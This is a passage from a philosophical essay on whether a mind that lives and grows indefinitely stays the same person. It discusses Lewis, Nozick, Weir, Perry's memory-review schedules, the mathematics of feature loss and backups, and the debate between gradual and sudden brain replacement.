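David Lewis agreed with Parfit that continuity and connectedness are what matter, but wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters as well. He treats a person as a series of short-lived stages. Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!* gives Lewis's definition of a person as a "maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages", where R is Lewis's name for continuity and connectedness. Every stage must be R-related to every other, and the series must include every stage it can without breaking that condition. Marta's Tuesday stages, for example, are not a person, because they belong to a longer series that meets the condition.

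A chain of day-to-day connections is therefore not enough for Lewis. He considers Methuselah, the biblical patriarch who lived for 969 years, and supposes that his memories and character fade so much that stages more than 137 years apart no longer have R to each other. Then no person in Methuselah's life lasts longer than 137 years. Any stretch of 137 years counts as a person, so the life contains many overlapping persons rather than seven who live one after another. If a stage lasts a day, there are about 304,000 persons in the life, and about 50,000 of them share any given day in the middle of it.

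On Lewis's theory, if Marta forgets as Methuselah does, her endless life contains endlessly many persons, and none of them is immortal. If she only adds features, and we measure connectedness by More's rule, all her stages are R-related and she is a single person who never ends. But if we require the earlier features to make up at least half of the later mind, and her mind doubles every century, no person lasts longer than a century. Whether growth ends Marta therefore depends on whether we measure how much of the earlier mind survives or how much of the later mind came from the earlier one.

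Parfit objected that Lewis cannot hold that both identity and R are what matters in survival. If two people share their early stages and one dies young, the shared stages are R-related to later stages that belong only to the other, so the wrong person survives. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that people who share a stage also share its thoughts, so neither can want his own survival in particular. The most ordinary desire they can have is "Let at least one of us survive", which is satisfied because one of them does survive.

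Lewis's reply was about a person who divides, but it has an odd consequence for Methuselah. On his five hundredth birthday, one of the persons who share his thoughts is about to end and another is just beginning. Their shared wish to survive is satisfied for the next 137 years. After that none of them is left, although an old man called Methuselah is still alive. So if Methuselah wants at five hundred to see his eight hundredth birthday, none of the persons who share that wish can live to see it.

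Campbell (2001), in *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?*, finds Lewis's theory highly implausible for reasons like this, and argues that he cannot rescue it by counting stages instead of persons. Lewis also admitted that the cutoff was more or less arbitrary. Moving it from 137 years to 138 would change every person in the middle of Methuselah's life without changing anything in the life itself.

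### Nozick's closest continuer

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a later being is you if it is your closest continuer and close enough. Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, explains that a continuer must grow out of your properties, and that closeness depends on which of those properties you give the most weight. On this view, if a faulty transporter produces two copies of you, one normal and one inside out, the normal copy is you.

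While there is only one Marta, the only question is whether she is close enough to her earlier self. But suppose that at thirty she leaves behind a copy that never grows. A century later, the copy resembles the woman of thirty much more than the enlarged Marta does. If similarity in size of mind carries enough weight, the copy is Marta, and the mind that kept growing is someone else. If Marta gives more weight to an unbroken physical history, or to curiosity, the mind that kept growing may still be her. Whether the same growth preserves her identity therefore depends on what else exists and what she cares about.

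What Marta cares about can change too. Nozick holds that a self can choose new weights and apply them to its own past. Barrette worries that this makes survival too easy. He imagines a Jewish man under the Nazis who can save his family only by sincerely becoming a Nazi. Afterward, the man seems able to use his new weights to count himself as the same person, however little remains of what he used to love. Likewise, if Marta could reset her weights each century, she could always declare herself a close enough continuer of her predecessor.

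As a remedy, Barrette proposes that a radical change preserves a person to the extent that the change is valuable. He borrows Nozick's account of value, on which something is more valuable the more diverse the material it unifies. On this amended theory, a growing mind that integrates what it learns could become more definitely itself over time, while a mind whose parts became less connected would become less so. But the remedy depends on an objective measure of value, so anyone who doubts that such a measure exists has no reason to accept the remedy.

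### Bodies and souls

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson (2017) argues that people are material things, most likely animals, and that a material thing survives only if some of its matter carries over. It may eventually replace all its parts, as human bodies replace nearly all their atoms, but not all at once. Olson thinks a person can no more be sent by telegraph than a stone or a dog can, so transferring someone's psychological information to a computer would leave the person behind.

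He illustrates the trouble with copying by imagining two societies, one Austrian and one British, that own the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrians want to bring Wittgenstein back to life. The British think he has suffered enough and want only a replica to question. It seems both would have to do the same thing, so if uploading could revive him, there would be no difference between Wittgenstein and a replica of him. The same doubt applies to a Marta rebuilt from her archive.

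Olson's principle allows growth, since a body can add matter gradually. It is harder to say whether what Marta adds becomes part of her. If she is an animal, new brain tissue plausibly does, but a computer the size of a planet plausibly doesn't, even if she thinks with its help. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, points out that living things generate, organise and regulate themselves, while machines depend on factories and power grids. On the bodily view, Marta might stay human-sized while the machine attached to her did almost all the thinking. She would survive the growth, but most of it would have happened to something else. She would die when the animal died, even if the machine's thoughts continued without interruption.

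If identity is instead a further fact, perhaps the presence of an indivisible soul, Marta could double forever, lose every memory or change completely, and still be wholly Marta. But for the same reason, nothing about her mind could prove that she had survived. If another soul had replaced hers in the twelfth century, the new person would still remember Marta's childhood and sincerely use her name.

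Thirty centuries of growing more intelligent would not help Marta work out which changes preserve identity. Some writers hope that a superintelligent AI could do this, but Weir (2024) argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that no amount of computing can derive facts about identity from physical and psychological facts that do not determine them.

### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits. Many hope to replace their brains with artificial parts or upload their minds, and so become posthumans, beings so enhanced that they are no longer clearly human. Weir argues that their case for this rests on two incompatible views of identity.

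People usually want to become posthuman because they hope to escape death and enjoy a far better life. According to Parfit, the special concern for your own future behind that hope makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity. But people usually think they can become posthuman because they believe a person is a pattern of memories, values and attitudes, which technology could preserve. This reductionist view denies that there is any such further fact, so if Parfit is right, it undermines the special concern that made the posthuman future attractive.

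A transhumanist might keep reductionism but deny that it makes survival unimportant. Ernest Sosa compares us to someone who loves cubes but has no interest in solids with six square faces. When she learns that cubes are solids of this kind, she should keep valuing cubes and start valuing such solids too. In the same way, we should value psychological continuity once we learn that our survival consists in it. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably lose interest on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

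The right comparison depends on why people care about survival. Amethyst is a good match if they care because they believe in something like a soul. But a person who has never believed in souls can fear death just as much, and Weir would have to show that this person's fear rests on some other mistake about what they are.

Mark Johnston is more cautious than Sosa. He grants that identity is not what matters in bizarre cases such as double copying, but denies that we can conclude anything about ordinary life from this. Weir points out that Johnston's view offers transhumanists little reassurance, since their plans consist of bizarre cases. He also considers Lewis's shared stages and rejects them for much the same reasons as Parfit.

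One can instead accept the further fact and argue that people would keep it. David Chalmers imagines engineers replacing a brain one per cent at a time with circuits that do the same work. He says that if the first step killed you, ordinary loss of brain cells might be killing you too, and that each later step is much like the first. Weir replies that he could probably survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego bricks, do the work of the tissue they replace, but this difference helps his argument only if preserving a brain's functions preserves the person, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

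A transhumanist could also give up the goal of personal survival. Nick Bostrom suggests that we might be satisfied if parts of ourselves survived and flourished, even in someone who no longer counted as the same person. Weir accepts that this position is consistent, but doubts that it will appeal to many people. He would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than through a digital replica.

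Weir thinks that whichever reply transhumanists choose, they have reason to prefer modest enhancements. Those who value psychological connections should keep them as strong as possible, and those who believe in a further fact should avoid changes that might accidentally replace them with someone else. The second piece of advice applies to Marta, since nobody knows how much change is too much for a soul. The first applies only if growth weakens her connections. If she only adds features and More's rule is right, she can add as much as she likes, provided she is careful about what she loses. Weir's argument is also mainly about replacing the whole nervous system, and he leaves open how far the dilemma applies to other changes.

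### Whether radical enhancement ends the person

Susan Schneider treats the same worry as a practical risk. In an excerpt from *Artificial You* (2019) published by Nautilus, she warns that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their lives, because they do not know which theory of identity is true. If a person is essentially her brain, replacing it with chips destroys her. If she is essentially a pattern of mental processes, she survives a change of substrate as long as the pattern continues.

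Schneider thinks the pattern view fails as well. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but finds himself still in the scanner with the tumour, while the android goes off to live as Jake. Both have Jake's pattern, so the pattern alone cannot be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers also requiring a person to trace a continuous path through space and time. That makes the man in the scanner the real Jake, but it also rules out survival by uploading.

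This is a strong argument against copying, but Marta can grow without making any copies, and her path through space and time is unbroken. Schneider's further claim, that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you, does apply to her. A pattern theorist has to worry about that, because a pattern that doubles every century doesn't stay the same. But the claim is weak until someone says how many changes are too many and why. Coseru suggests that part of the problem is the assumption that identity and change are incompatible. If a living thing is a process, it persists by changing, and its identity depends on whether the process continues.

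Nicholas Agar's objection is more about what the enhanced person would value. He argues that radical enhancement, by which he means raising human abilities far beyond what is now possible, threatens a person's connection to her earlier life, because human experiences and projects may mean little to a being with such abilities. Marta might remember every violin she repaired and no longer see why anyone would repair one. On More's rule, that would be a loss, since caring about violins was one of her early features. But Agar would need to show that growth must cause this loss, rather than just accompany it.

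Walker's *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (2008) had already answered an older version of the worry. Aristotle held that you cannot wish, for your friend's own sake, that he become a god, because the god would no longer be your friend. Walker notes that if Aristotle is correct, this also limits people's rights. Marta's right to do as she likes with her own body would not justify a change that ends her and creates someone else, because the new person never agreed to it.

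Walker's main reply is that we may be picturing the change as too sudden. If your friend became a little wiser each day for decades, you would be less inclined to say he had died. The change from a human zygote to an adult is just as radical, and people survive it. Walker adds that a person may survive even a sudden change. He imagines a human-like species whose babies turn into fluent, fully informed adults overnight, and asks whether its members would be wrong to say they had once been those babies.

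Walker presents these as suggestions for further work. They weaken the assumption that a great enough change must end a person, but they don't show that gradual change preserves her. We can't judge the difference over a thousand years by our failure to notice one from day to day, and Weir's Lego bricks would also go in one at a time. Walker's comparison with childhood is limited too, because a child stops growing when she becomes an adult and no one has seen what happens to a person who doesn't stop.

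### What thought experiments can establish

Thought experiments can test whether a theory contradicts itself and whether one of two things that normally occur together can occur without the other. Reid's example of the general tests the simple memory theory for contradiction. Parfit's example of double copying shows that continuity can occur without identity, because it describes a case in which continuity holds and identity cannot. For either argument to work, the description must make sense, but the imagined events need not be likely.

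Thought experiments are weak evidence about what would happen to a person. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that a person could survive uploading, but he also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. In that argument, engineers make a digital copy of you while you are still alive. The copy would not be you, and destroying you afterwards could hardly turn it into you. Both arguments start from judgements that most people would accept, so at least one of those judgements must be wrong, and imagining the cases more vividly doesn't reveal which.

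The wording of a story can also affect the answer. Martin describes his operation as the end of a person's identity, while More sees the same operation as leaving someone with fewer memories and many new abilities. Our reactions come from lives in which body, memory and character nearly always stay together, so they may be a poor guide when these separate, as they do throughout Marta's life after her first century or so.

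On a reductionist view, there may be no further fact that could make the reactions right. Parfit imagines beings with everlasting bodies and says they can choose between saying "I" and "one of my future selves" without being mistaken either way. But they can be mistaken about how many memories, intentions and traits connect one time in their lives to another. In a thought experiment, we can stipulate that Marta keeps them all as she grows. Whether a real mind could do so depends on how it forgets and how its new abilities affect its old habits.

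## How much of the early self remains: losses and dilution in numbers

A real mind would probably lose some of its early features each year, and over endless time even small losses may leave none. Dilution is a separate problem because it affects even the features that survive, which become a smaller share of the mind as it grows. Loss and dilution are calculated differently, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

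### When endless losses leave something behind

Count the features Marta has at thirty. Suppose that a fraction e_1 of them disappears in the first year, a fraction e_2 of the rest in the second, and so on. After T years, the fraction that remains is

(1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × ... × (1 − e_T).

As long as no single year removes everything, this product stays above some positive number forever if the losses e_1 + e_2 + ... have a finite total, and falls to zero if the total is infinite. Warner (2024) proves this standard result in *Zeros*. Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), the product is never more than exp(−(e_1 + ... + e_T)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the total is finite, the losses after some year add up to less than a half, so more than half of what Marta still has at that point lasts forever.

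If Marta loses 1 per cent of her remaining early features each year, she has half of them after 69 years and about 0.004 per cent after a thousand. At any constant rate of loss, however low, the share that remains approaches zero over time.

Suppose instead that she loses 1/(t+1) of what is left in year t. She then keeps 1/2 in the first year, 2/3 of that in the second and 3/4 of that in the third. In the product of these fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, so 1/(T+1) remains after T years. The fraction she loses shrinks every year, but what remains still approaches zero because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no finite total.

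If she loses 1/(t+1)^2 of what remains in year t, the losses are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on. After T years, a similar cancellation leaves (1/2) × (T+2)/(T+1), which falls towards one half but never reaches it.

| Loss in year t | Left after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | nothing |
| 1/(t+1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | nothing |
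| 1/(t+1)^2 | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | half |

So a mind can, without contradiction, grow forever and keep losing parts of its early self while always retaining at least half of it. The formula doesn't include growth, so Marta's abilities could double every century without changing this result.

The model's main assumption is that we can count features separately. Marta's refusal to lie might count as one feature or as a thousand, one for each person she is honest with. Features also depend on one another. If she forgets how her brother talked, she may no longer find his letters funny.

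The formula also counts all features equally, regardless of which ones survive. If half the features survive at random, any ten that Marta cares about have about one chance in a thousand of all surviving. The formula also treats the early self as endlessly divisible, but if some of a finite set of features last forever, the losses must eventually stop. With exactly a thousand features and the third pattern of loss, Marta can expect to lose less than one more feature in all the time after year 500.

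She could never learn from experience that her losses had a finite total, since a thousand years of shrinking losses could be the start of a series with a finite total or an infinite one. Predicting her losses may be no easier. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a paper that treats lasting forever as a question of probability and computation, uses Turing's halting problem to illustrate a problem for anything that relies on intelligence to survive and can modify itself. Turing's result is that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

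### What copies can protect

Marta could make her losses shrink by keeping backups. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, apply the same product formula to a person or a piece of information that exists in several copies. If each copy has a probability μ of destruction in a given year, and the copies fail independently, all N of them fail in the same year with probability μ^N. A fixed number of backups only postpones the loss of every copy, because the yearly risk stays constant. For a chance of surviving forever, it is enough for the number of copies to grow with the logarithm of time.

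Suppose each copy of Marta's harbour-wall memory has a 1 per cent chance of destruction a year, and she always replaces lost copies from surviving ones. She keeps one copy for the first nine years, two through year 99, three through year 999, and adds another each time the year number gains a digit. The memory then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever.

Backups take up space that could hold other memories. In a 1997 post on what he called the galaxy brain problem, Sandberg compared a store of N memories with one backup each to a store of 2N memories with none. The store without backups holds twice as much at first. But if p is the probability that a stored item fails, the backed-up store is worth 1/(2p) times as much in the long run, or fifty times as much when p is 1 per cent.

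Copying can introduce errors too. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, follow a single yes-or-no fact through endless generations of copies. In one version, each new copy takes the majority answer from three randomly chosen copies in the previous generation, and each of the three answers has the same chance of being misread. If that chance is below one in six, and the number of copies per generation grows fast enough in proportion to the logarithm of time, the original fact can still be recovered more reliably than by guessing after any number of generations.

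If the number of copies in each generation grows too slowly, the fact disappears, whatever rule the copies follow. With three readings per copy and a 1 per cent error rate, adding one copy each time the number of generations grows 125,000-fold is too slow. A mind must grow at the same logarithmic rate to avoid repetition, so one that grows at any noticeable pace can add copies of its early memories much faster than that.

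Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to come from risks that affect every copy at once. If such a risk never falls towards zero, extra copies cannot save the memory. They give the example of copies that all sit around one unstable star. A change in Marta herself would also be a shared risk. If she stops caring about the harbour wall and deletes the memory, or can no longer make sense of it, all her copies fail together.

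### Hart's objection and Perry's schedules

Memories that are copied perfectly still become a smaller share of a growing mind. George Hart used this as an argument against immortality in *The Immortal's Dilemma*, a 2003 essay published by the secularist website Internet Infidels. He argues that an immortal who forgets her experiences might as well not have had them. If her mind expands to hold them, she changes so much that she becomes "more like a line of descendants instead of a single individual". Even if she forgets nothing, each experience becomes "a diminishing percent of an infinitely expanding circle of experience", so her first seventy years come to mean less and less.

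The percentages do shrink, but Hart's argument also requires that an experience matter less as it becomes a smaller percentage of a life. Ordinary life has counterexamples. A woman's wedding day is about one in 11,000 of the days she has lived by thirty and one in 25,000 by seventy, yet it may matter more to her at seventy.

Mike Perry replied to Hart in *Deconstructing Deathism* (2013, first published in 2004). Perry devoted decades to the cryonics organisation Alcor (Cannon, *In Memory of Mike Perry*, 2026). He first addresses Hart's claim that anything that remains possible forever is certain to happen, so every immortal will at some point want to die. The claim holds if the yearly chance stays fixed, but not if it falls fast enough. If the chance of a serious wish to die starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every century, the chance that such a wish ever comes is 77 per cent. By the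 same arithmetic, if Marta's yearly losses started at 1 per cent and halved every century, she would keep about 23 per cent of her early features forever.

Perry takes dilution more seriously. The record of a person's first century has a fixed size of N bits, while the whole mind has M bits and keeps growing. If Marta's memory doubles every century, N is about a trillionth of M after forty centuries. Extra copies of the N bits add no information. Perry argues that periodically rebuilding the early Marta from her record would not help either, because each rebuilt Marta would repeat the same limited experiences until growth diluted her again.

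Perry's main reply is that a tiny share can still be important. A librarian need not value old books less when new ones arrive, and a book can influence a scholar who seldom opens it. Perry adds that a growing mind could choose how much time to give its past. He divides time into "prime time" for current affairs and "archive time" for reviewing old records.

If Marta divided her archive time equally among all the centuries she had lived, the first century would get 1/n of that time during the nth. She would return to the first century infinitely many times, but less and less often, and the total time she spent on it would grow as slowly as the sum of her yearly additions of one unit, then a half, then a third.

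Perry's first schedule avoids this by giving the nth century a permanent share of 2^-n of the archive time. The first century always gets half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and these shares add up to one. But they fall so quickly that the fortieth century gets about a trillionth, or three thousandths of a second in every hundred years of archive time.

His second schedule gives the nth century a share of

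c × (1/(n+c−1) − 1/(n+c)),

where c is any positive number. With c = 10, the first century gets 10 × (1/10 − 1/11), which is 9.1 per cent (Perry rounds it to 10), and the fortieth gets 0.4 per cent. When we add the shares, the fraction subtracted for each century cancels the one added for the next. The first n centuries therefore receive 1 − c/(n+c) in total, which approaches one as n grows. If archive time is a tenth of all time, the first century gets about 13 minutes a day and the fortieth about 35 seconds.

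This answers Hart's worry about shrinking percentages, at least for percentages of attention. But no schedule can give every century a substantial share. The shares cannot add up to more than one, so at most a hundred centuries can ever have at least 1 per cent each. With c = 10, only 22 do, and half of all archive time goes to the first ten centuries forever. Perry thinks it is right to favour the formative years and suggests using prime time for recent events. That neglects the middle of a long life. When Marta is a million years old, her five-thousandth century is neither formative nor recent, and it gets less than a millionth of her archive time.

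It is also strange to give a permanent share of Marta's time to a record that never grows. If her thinking doubled in speed every century, after thirty centuries she could read the record of her first century a billion times as often in the same share of her time. She would have to either reread it in the same way each time or find new things in it because she had changed.

### Review in a memory that fades

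Human memories need review for the more basic reason that they fade without it. Reddy, Labutov and colleagues (2016), in *Unbounded Human Learning*, analysed about 860,000 reviews by users of a flashcard program. In the model they adopted, the probability of recalling an item is exp(−θd/q), where θ is the item's difficulty, d is the time since its last review, and q rises by one with each success and drops by one with each failure. A learner who always succeeds can therefore lengthen the gaps between reviews in proportion to q without raising the risk of forgetting.

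If Marta's memory worked like this forever, and her first gap was one day, she could keep an item for a century with about 270 reviews, and for ten thousand years with about ten times as many. This stretches a model of flashcard users far beyond its data, but it shows how early memories could survive even if the share of attention they received shrank towards zero.

It also suggests a different schedule from Perry's. *Optimizing Human Learning* (Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2017) shows that for two standard models of memory, the best times to review an item depend on the current probability of recalling it. On that schedule, Marta would review whatever she was in danger of forgetting, whichever century it came from.

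Growth and loss are linked in a memory of this kind. Reddy and colleagues' model predicted that learning breaks down sharply when new items arrive too fast, and their online experiment confirmed this. *Education of a model student* likewise derives limits on how quickly a student can take on new material while still reviewing the old. If Marta's capacity for review did not grow with her intake, learning faster would mean losing more.

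### Whether the reader is still the same self

A schedule can ensure that someone reads Marta's early records, but a biographer could follow the same schedule without becoming Marta.

Perry had set a stricter standard a few years earlier. *Forever for All* (2000) requires a survivor to be reasonably connected to the earlier person and to identify with that person. The survivor must have authentic recollections and a genuine feeling that "I was there and I am now here". Perry does not count living on through works or reputation as survival. His schedules provide access to the past, which is not enough to meet that standard.

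He also quotes a case of access without identification. The theologian John Hick kept a diary when he was fifteen. As an older man, he knew that the diary was his and remembered some of the events in it. He followed the boy's career "with interest and sympathy" but did not feel that the boy was himself. Reading the diary more often might have taught Hick more about the boy without changing that feeling.

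Perry replies that he can identify with himself even in early childhood, so Hick's detachment is not universal. He also proposes that people have an "ambience", a general feeling of being a particular individual that comes from past experiences without referring to any of them. Ambience would reduce the need for frequent recall, though he doubts that it would be enough without memories. It also might not stay constant, because if it comes from the whole of Marta's past, a growing share of it will come from her later centuries.

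Finally, he suggests that minds fit to live forever would be benevolent, and that their regard for people in general would extend to their earlier selves. This seems to prove too little, because if Marta at three thousand cares about the girl on the harbour wall only as she cares about everyone, the girl survives in her no more than a stranger does.

### Whether a memory keeps its meaning

In *Self-Improvising Memory* (2024), the biologist Michael Levin describes a memory as a message from a past self that a later self has to interpret. He doubts that the purpose of memory is exact preservation, and thinks living things preserve what is important in a memory and sacrifice the details. For example, a caterpillar's knowledge of where to find leaves would be useless to the butterfly it becomes unless that knowledge changed to suit the new body.

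Levin also notes that recalling a memory in a brain changes it, which is a problem for Perry's schedules. Suppose each review alters a thousandth of what is still original in a memory. By the product formula, half of the original is gone after 693 reviews, and under a schedule that guarantees endless review, the original share shrinks toward zero. The memories Marta reviewed most often would change the most.

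She could prevent this by keeping a master copy that reading does not alter, but she would still read it with a changed mind. Levin gives the example of two people who watch someone chop down a tree. They may agree on every detail, but in the long run one may remember progress and the other the destruction of an ecosystem. Marta at thirty may remember her fall as the day her brother pulled her out of the water. At three thousand, she might read the same record, with all N bits unchanged, and find only a child with poor balance.

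Levin does not see this as a failure, because he regards a self as a process that keeps reinterpreting its past to suit its present. He holds that a self that tried to stay fixed could not learn or grow. His biological examples are good evidence that useful information can survive drastic changes in the system that reads it. They do not settle whether the earlier self also survives, and his answer to that question depends on accepting that a self is such a process.

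His view also needs a limit on what counts as reinterpretation. Otherwise, Marta could never lose a memory as long as she read something into it. One possible test is whether her reading depends on what happened. If she would think exactly the same about her childhood had she never fallen, the memory no longer passes anything from the girl to her, even if the record is perfect.

### Lessons without a full record

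Marta might discard the record and keep only what she learned. Levin thinks that a being that changes radically carries the deep lessons of its experience into its new life, but not specific memories. This kind of learning compresses the past, and it works best when the past was regular.

Suppose Marta has had a thousand opportunities to lie. A list of what she did each time takes a thousand bits. If she never lied, the rule "never lie" replaces the whole list. If she lied on ten occasions, she can store the rule together with the exceptions in about 80 bits. If she then drops the exceptions, she keeps her honesty but loses the record of the ten lies, which may be what would tell her most about who she was.

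According to Kourken Michaelian's review of *Memory and the Self*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands holds that the act of remembering sometimes outlives what was remembered, in a "new, mutated form", and that this helps to support the continuity of the self. Marta might still feel uneasy near deep water centuries after forgetting her fall. The unease would be an effect of the girl's experience, although Marta could no longer say what it was about.

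Unlike a record, a lesson need not weaken as it is diluted. Marta's rule against lying may take up less than a trillionth of her memory and still govern everything she tells anyone, whether she has one conversation a day or a billion. Hart's percentages measure how much of a mind an early feature occupies, so they can be tiny for a rule that affects nearly everything the mind does.

But many different childhoods could have produced the same rule, so it preserves little of what was particular to Marta's. She can also revise a rule. If her honesty slowly became a habit of saying only what is technically true, and she had kept no record of how she used to speak, she would have no way to notice the change.

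## Gradual growth, sudden growth and the options in between

Many people who hope to enlarge a mind, or move it to a new substrate, want to go slowly because they think a person can survive many small changes more easily than one large one. But slow changes are harder to detect. If Marta's honesty vanished overnight, her friends would soon notice, whereas a gradual loss would be harder for them to see. The best-known arguments for going slowly are about replacement, where a machine takes over a brain's work without improving on it, and growth adds further complications.

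### Replacing a brain piece by piece

*Dualism Through Reductionism*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986), describes an early version. A patient lies awake while a robot surgeon examines a clump of about a hundred neurons, writes a program that models it and runs the program on a computer beside the table. The patient can press a button to switch between the clump and the program. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch to the program permanent, removes the clump and goes on to the next. By the end her whole mind runs on the computer, and she has never lost her train of thought.

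The button lets her check every step, but a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, or 860 million such clumps, so at ten seconds each the operation would last about 270 years. She would also miss any change too small to feel, and 860 million of those could add up to something she would have refused.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a man named Dave who has one per cent of his brain replaced each month for a hundred months. Throughout, Dave behaves as he always has and reports nothing unusual. If his consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron or something smaller would have ended it. If it faded, Dave would at some point have only a thin remnant of his experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that Dave probably stays fully conscious throughout. If Dave also stays awake, he has a single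 stream of consciousness from the first month to the last, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to say that he survives.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once. Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best answer is that the half-replaced stages help a person survive the move from one system to the next, so a process that skips them fails. He is unsure whether this is right, and would happily undergo the gradual operation but hesitate before the instant one.

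Philosophers disagree about the sudden version too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a related case, a teleporter that rebuilds people out of new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent the view that she dies. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, the figures were 67 and 22 per cent.

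### Whether speed matters in itself

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently accept gradual replacement and reject the sudden version. In their sudden version, engineers preserve a brain, slice it, scan the slices and build an artificial brain from the data. Wiley and Koene stipulate that both procedures produce objects identical down to the last atom. They then connect the two with an intermediate case, in which billions of artificial neurons already in place inside the head all take over at the flip of a switch.

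The first half of the argument compares that switch with scanning and copying. The main difference seems to be distance, since the copy may be across the room. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same spot as the neuron it replaces, so even inside the head each neuron's function jumps between 10 and 100 microns. Across 86 billion neurons, that adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. Anyone who thinks a move of a few metres is fatal and a move of a few microns is harmless has to say where the limit lies, or explain how a brain built at an intermediate distance could contain 30 per cent of the old person and 70 per cent of a new one.

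The second half compares the switch with slow replacement, which differs in rate. "Slow" is relative, since finishing in a hundred days means replacing 10,000 neurons a second around the clock, and finishing in one day means replacing a million a second. If the rate mattered, there would again have to be either a sharp cutoff, at which one extra neuron per second creates a different person, or a gradual blend of two people. Wiley and Koene see no evidence for either. They conclude that both procedures preserve the person or neither does, and they recommend saying that both do.

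This argument is strongest against someone who thinks a person is a pattern but still wants the slow operation. It is weaker against everyone else, because two things can be exactly alike and still be two separate things, like Parfit's billiard balls. A thing's history can also matter even when it leaves no trace, as with an original painting and a flawless forgery. Wiley and Koene prefer to compare a person to a book or a song, which remains one thing in many copies, but a critic need not accept that comparison.

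Someone who agrees with Olson that a material thing can replace its parts gradually, though not all at once, also has a reason to treat the slow and sudden operations differently. In the slow one, each new part joins a working brain that is still mostly old, while in the sudden one nothing carries over. On this view, speed matters only because a faster operation leaves less overlap between old and new. The amount of overlap required may be vague, but many ordinary conditions are vague in the same way, such as how much hair a person needs not to be bald.

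The argument also assumes that fast and slow changes end in the same result, which isn't true of growth. Suppose Marta could become a thousand times more capable either in one night or over ten centuries. The slow route would give her a thousand years of experiences and friendships, and she would use each new ability before gaining the next. So speed can change what she becomes, even if it doesn't directly affect whether she survives.

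Small steps are also more troubling in growth than in replacement. Wiley and Koene consider the objection that their argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. They reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas people disagree about whether the two ends differ at all in uploading. This is a fair reply for replacement, but the puzzle still applies to growth because its two ends obviously differ.

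Moravec describes where the small steps might lead. A mind in a computer can hold more memories than a brain, but not everything its civilisation knows, so it has to choose what to keep. Other people's skills will often be better than its own, and it will be strongly tempted to replace its own with theirs. Every exchange may be an improvement, and none need be large. In the long run, he predicts, people will "remember mostly other people's experiences", while their original memories circulate through the population. The idea of a separate "you" becomes fuzzy and gives way to larger, communal selves. Moravec welcomes this change.

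### What slowness might provide

Marta might still prefer to grow slowly for at least three reasons. She may want an unbroken chain between her earlier and later selves, time to integrate each change, or a chance to stop. These reasons don't all require the same kind of slowness.

A chain requires small steps, but they may follow one another very quickly. Moravec imagines that a mind in a computer could turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster. A century of thinking would then take 37 days, with as many steps as before. If Marta wants a chain, she should measure her growth against her own thoughts rather than calendar time. Chalmers extends the idea from replacement to enhancement. If engineers overhauled his mind one component at a time until its architecture was wholly different, and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the last, he thinks it would be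 reasonable to say he had survived. But this is continuity in Parfit's sense, so the first and last stages may still have nothing directly in common.

Integration takes time, and how much depends on the change. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as the reader's possible future self, who has read every human library and has feelings that humans have no words for. The future self promises that the reader will never have to leap off a precipice, because the transformation "can be as gradual as the process that grew the baby you were". It also mentions ideas that only someone with very wide experience can form. The ability to form such ideas would be nearly useless to Marta on the first morning, but growing slowly would let her gain the experience as the ability develops.

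The letter is more an appeal than an argument. It urges people to build themselves up "without ever crushing your cores", but it doesn't define a core or explain why gradual growth would spare it. The comparison with babies is not entirely reassuring either, since adults remember almost nothing from infancy.

Changing slowly also makes it easier to find out what each change has done. If Marta makes ten changes in one night and wakes up irritable, the cause could be any one of the ten, or any of the 45 pairs acting together. If she makes one change a year, she has a much better chance of finding the cause. Bukatin conjectures in *Pondering invariants for selfmods* that self-modifying software can keep its invariants more easily if the changes are gradual and it controls their rate.

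Some additions may be impossible to integrate, however gradually they are made. In Egan's (2002) science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder*, people can live for thousands of years and run their minds on many kinds of hardware. One character argues that a complete record of a life counts as memory only if any part of it can come to mind in response to later thoughts, and that nobody allows this because the flood of associations would drive them mad. Marta could store her whole past but be able to integrate only a small selection of it.

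### Why a chance to stop may not be enough

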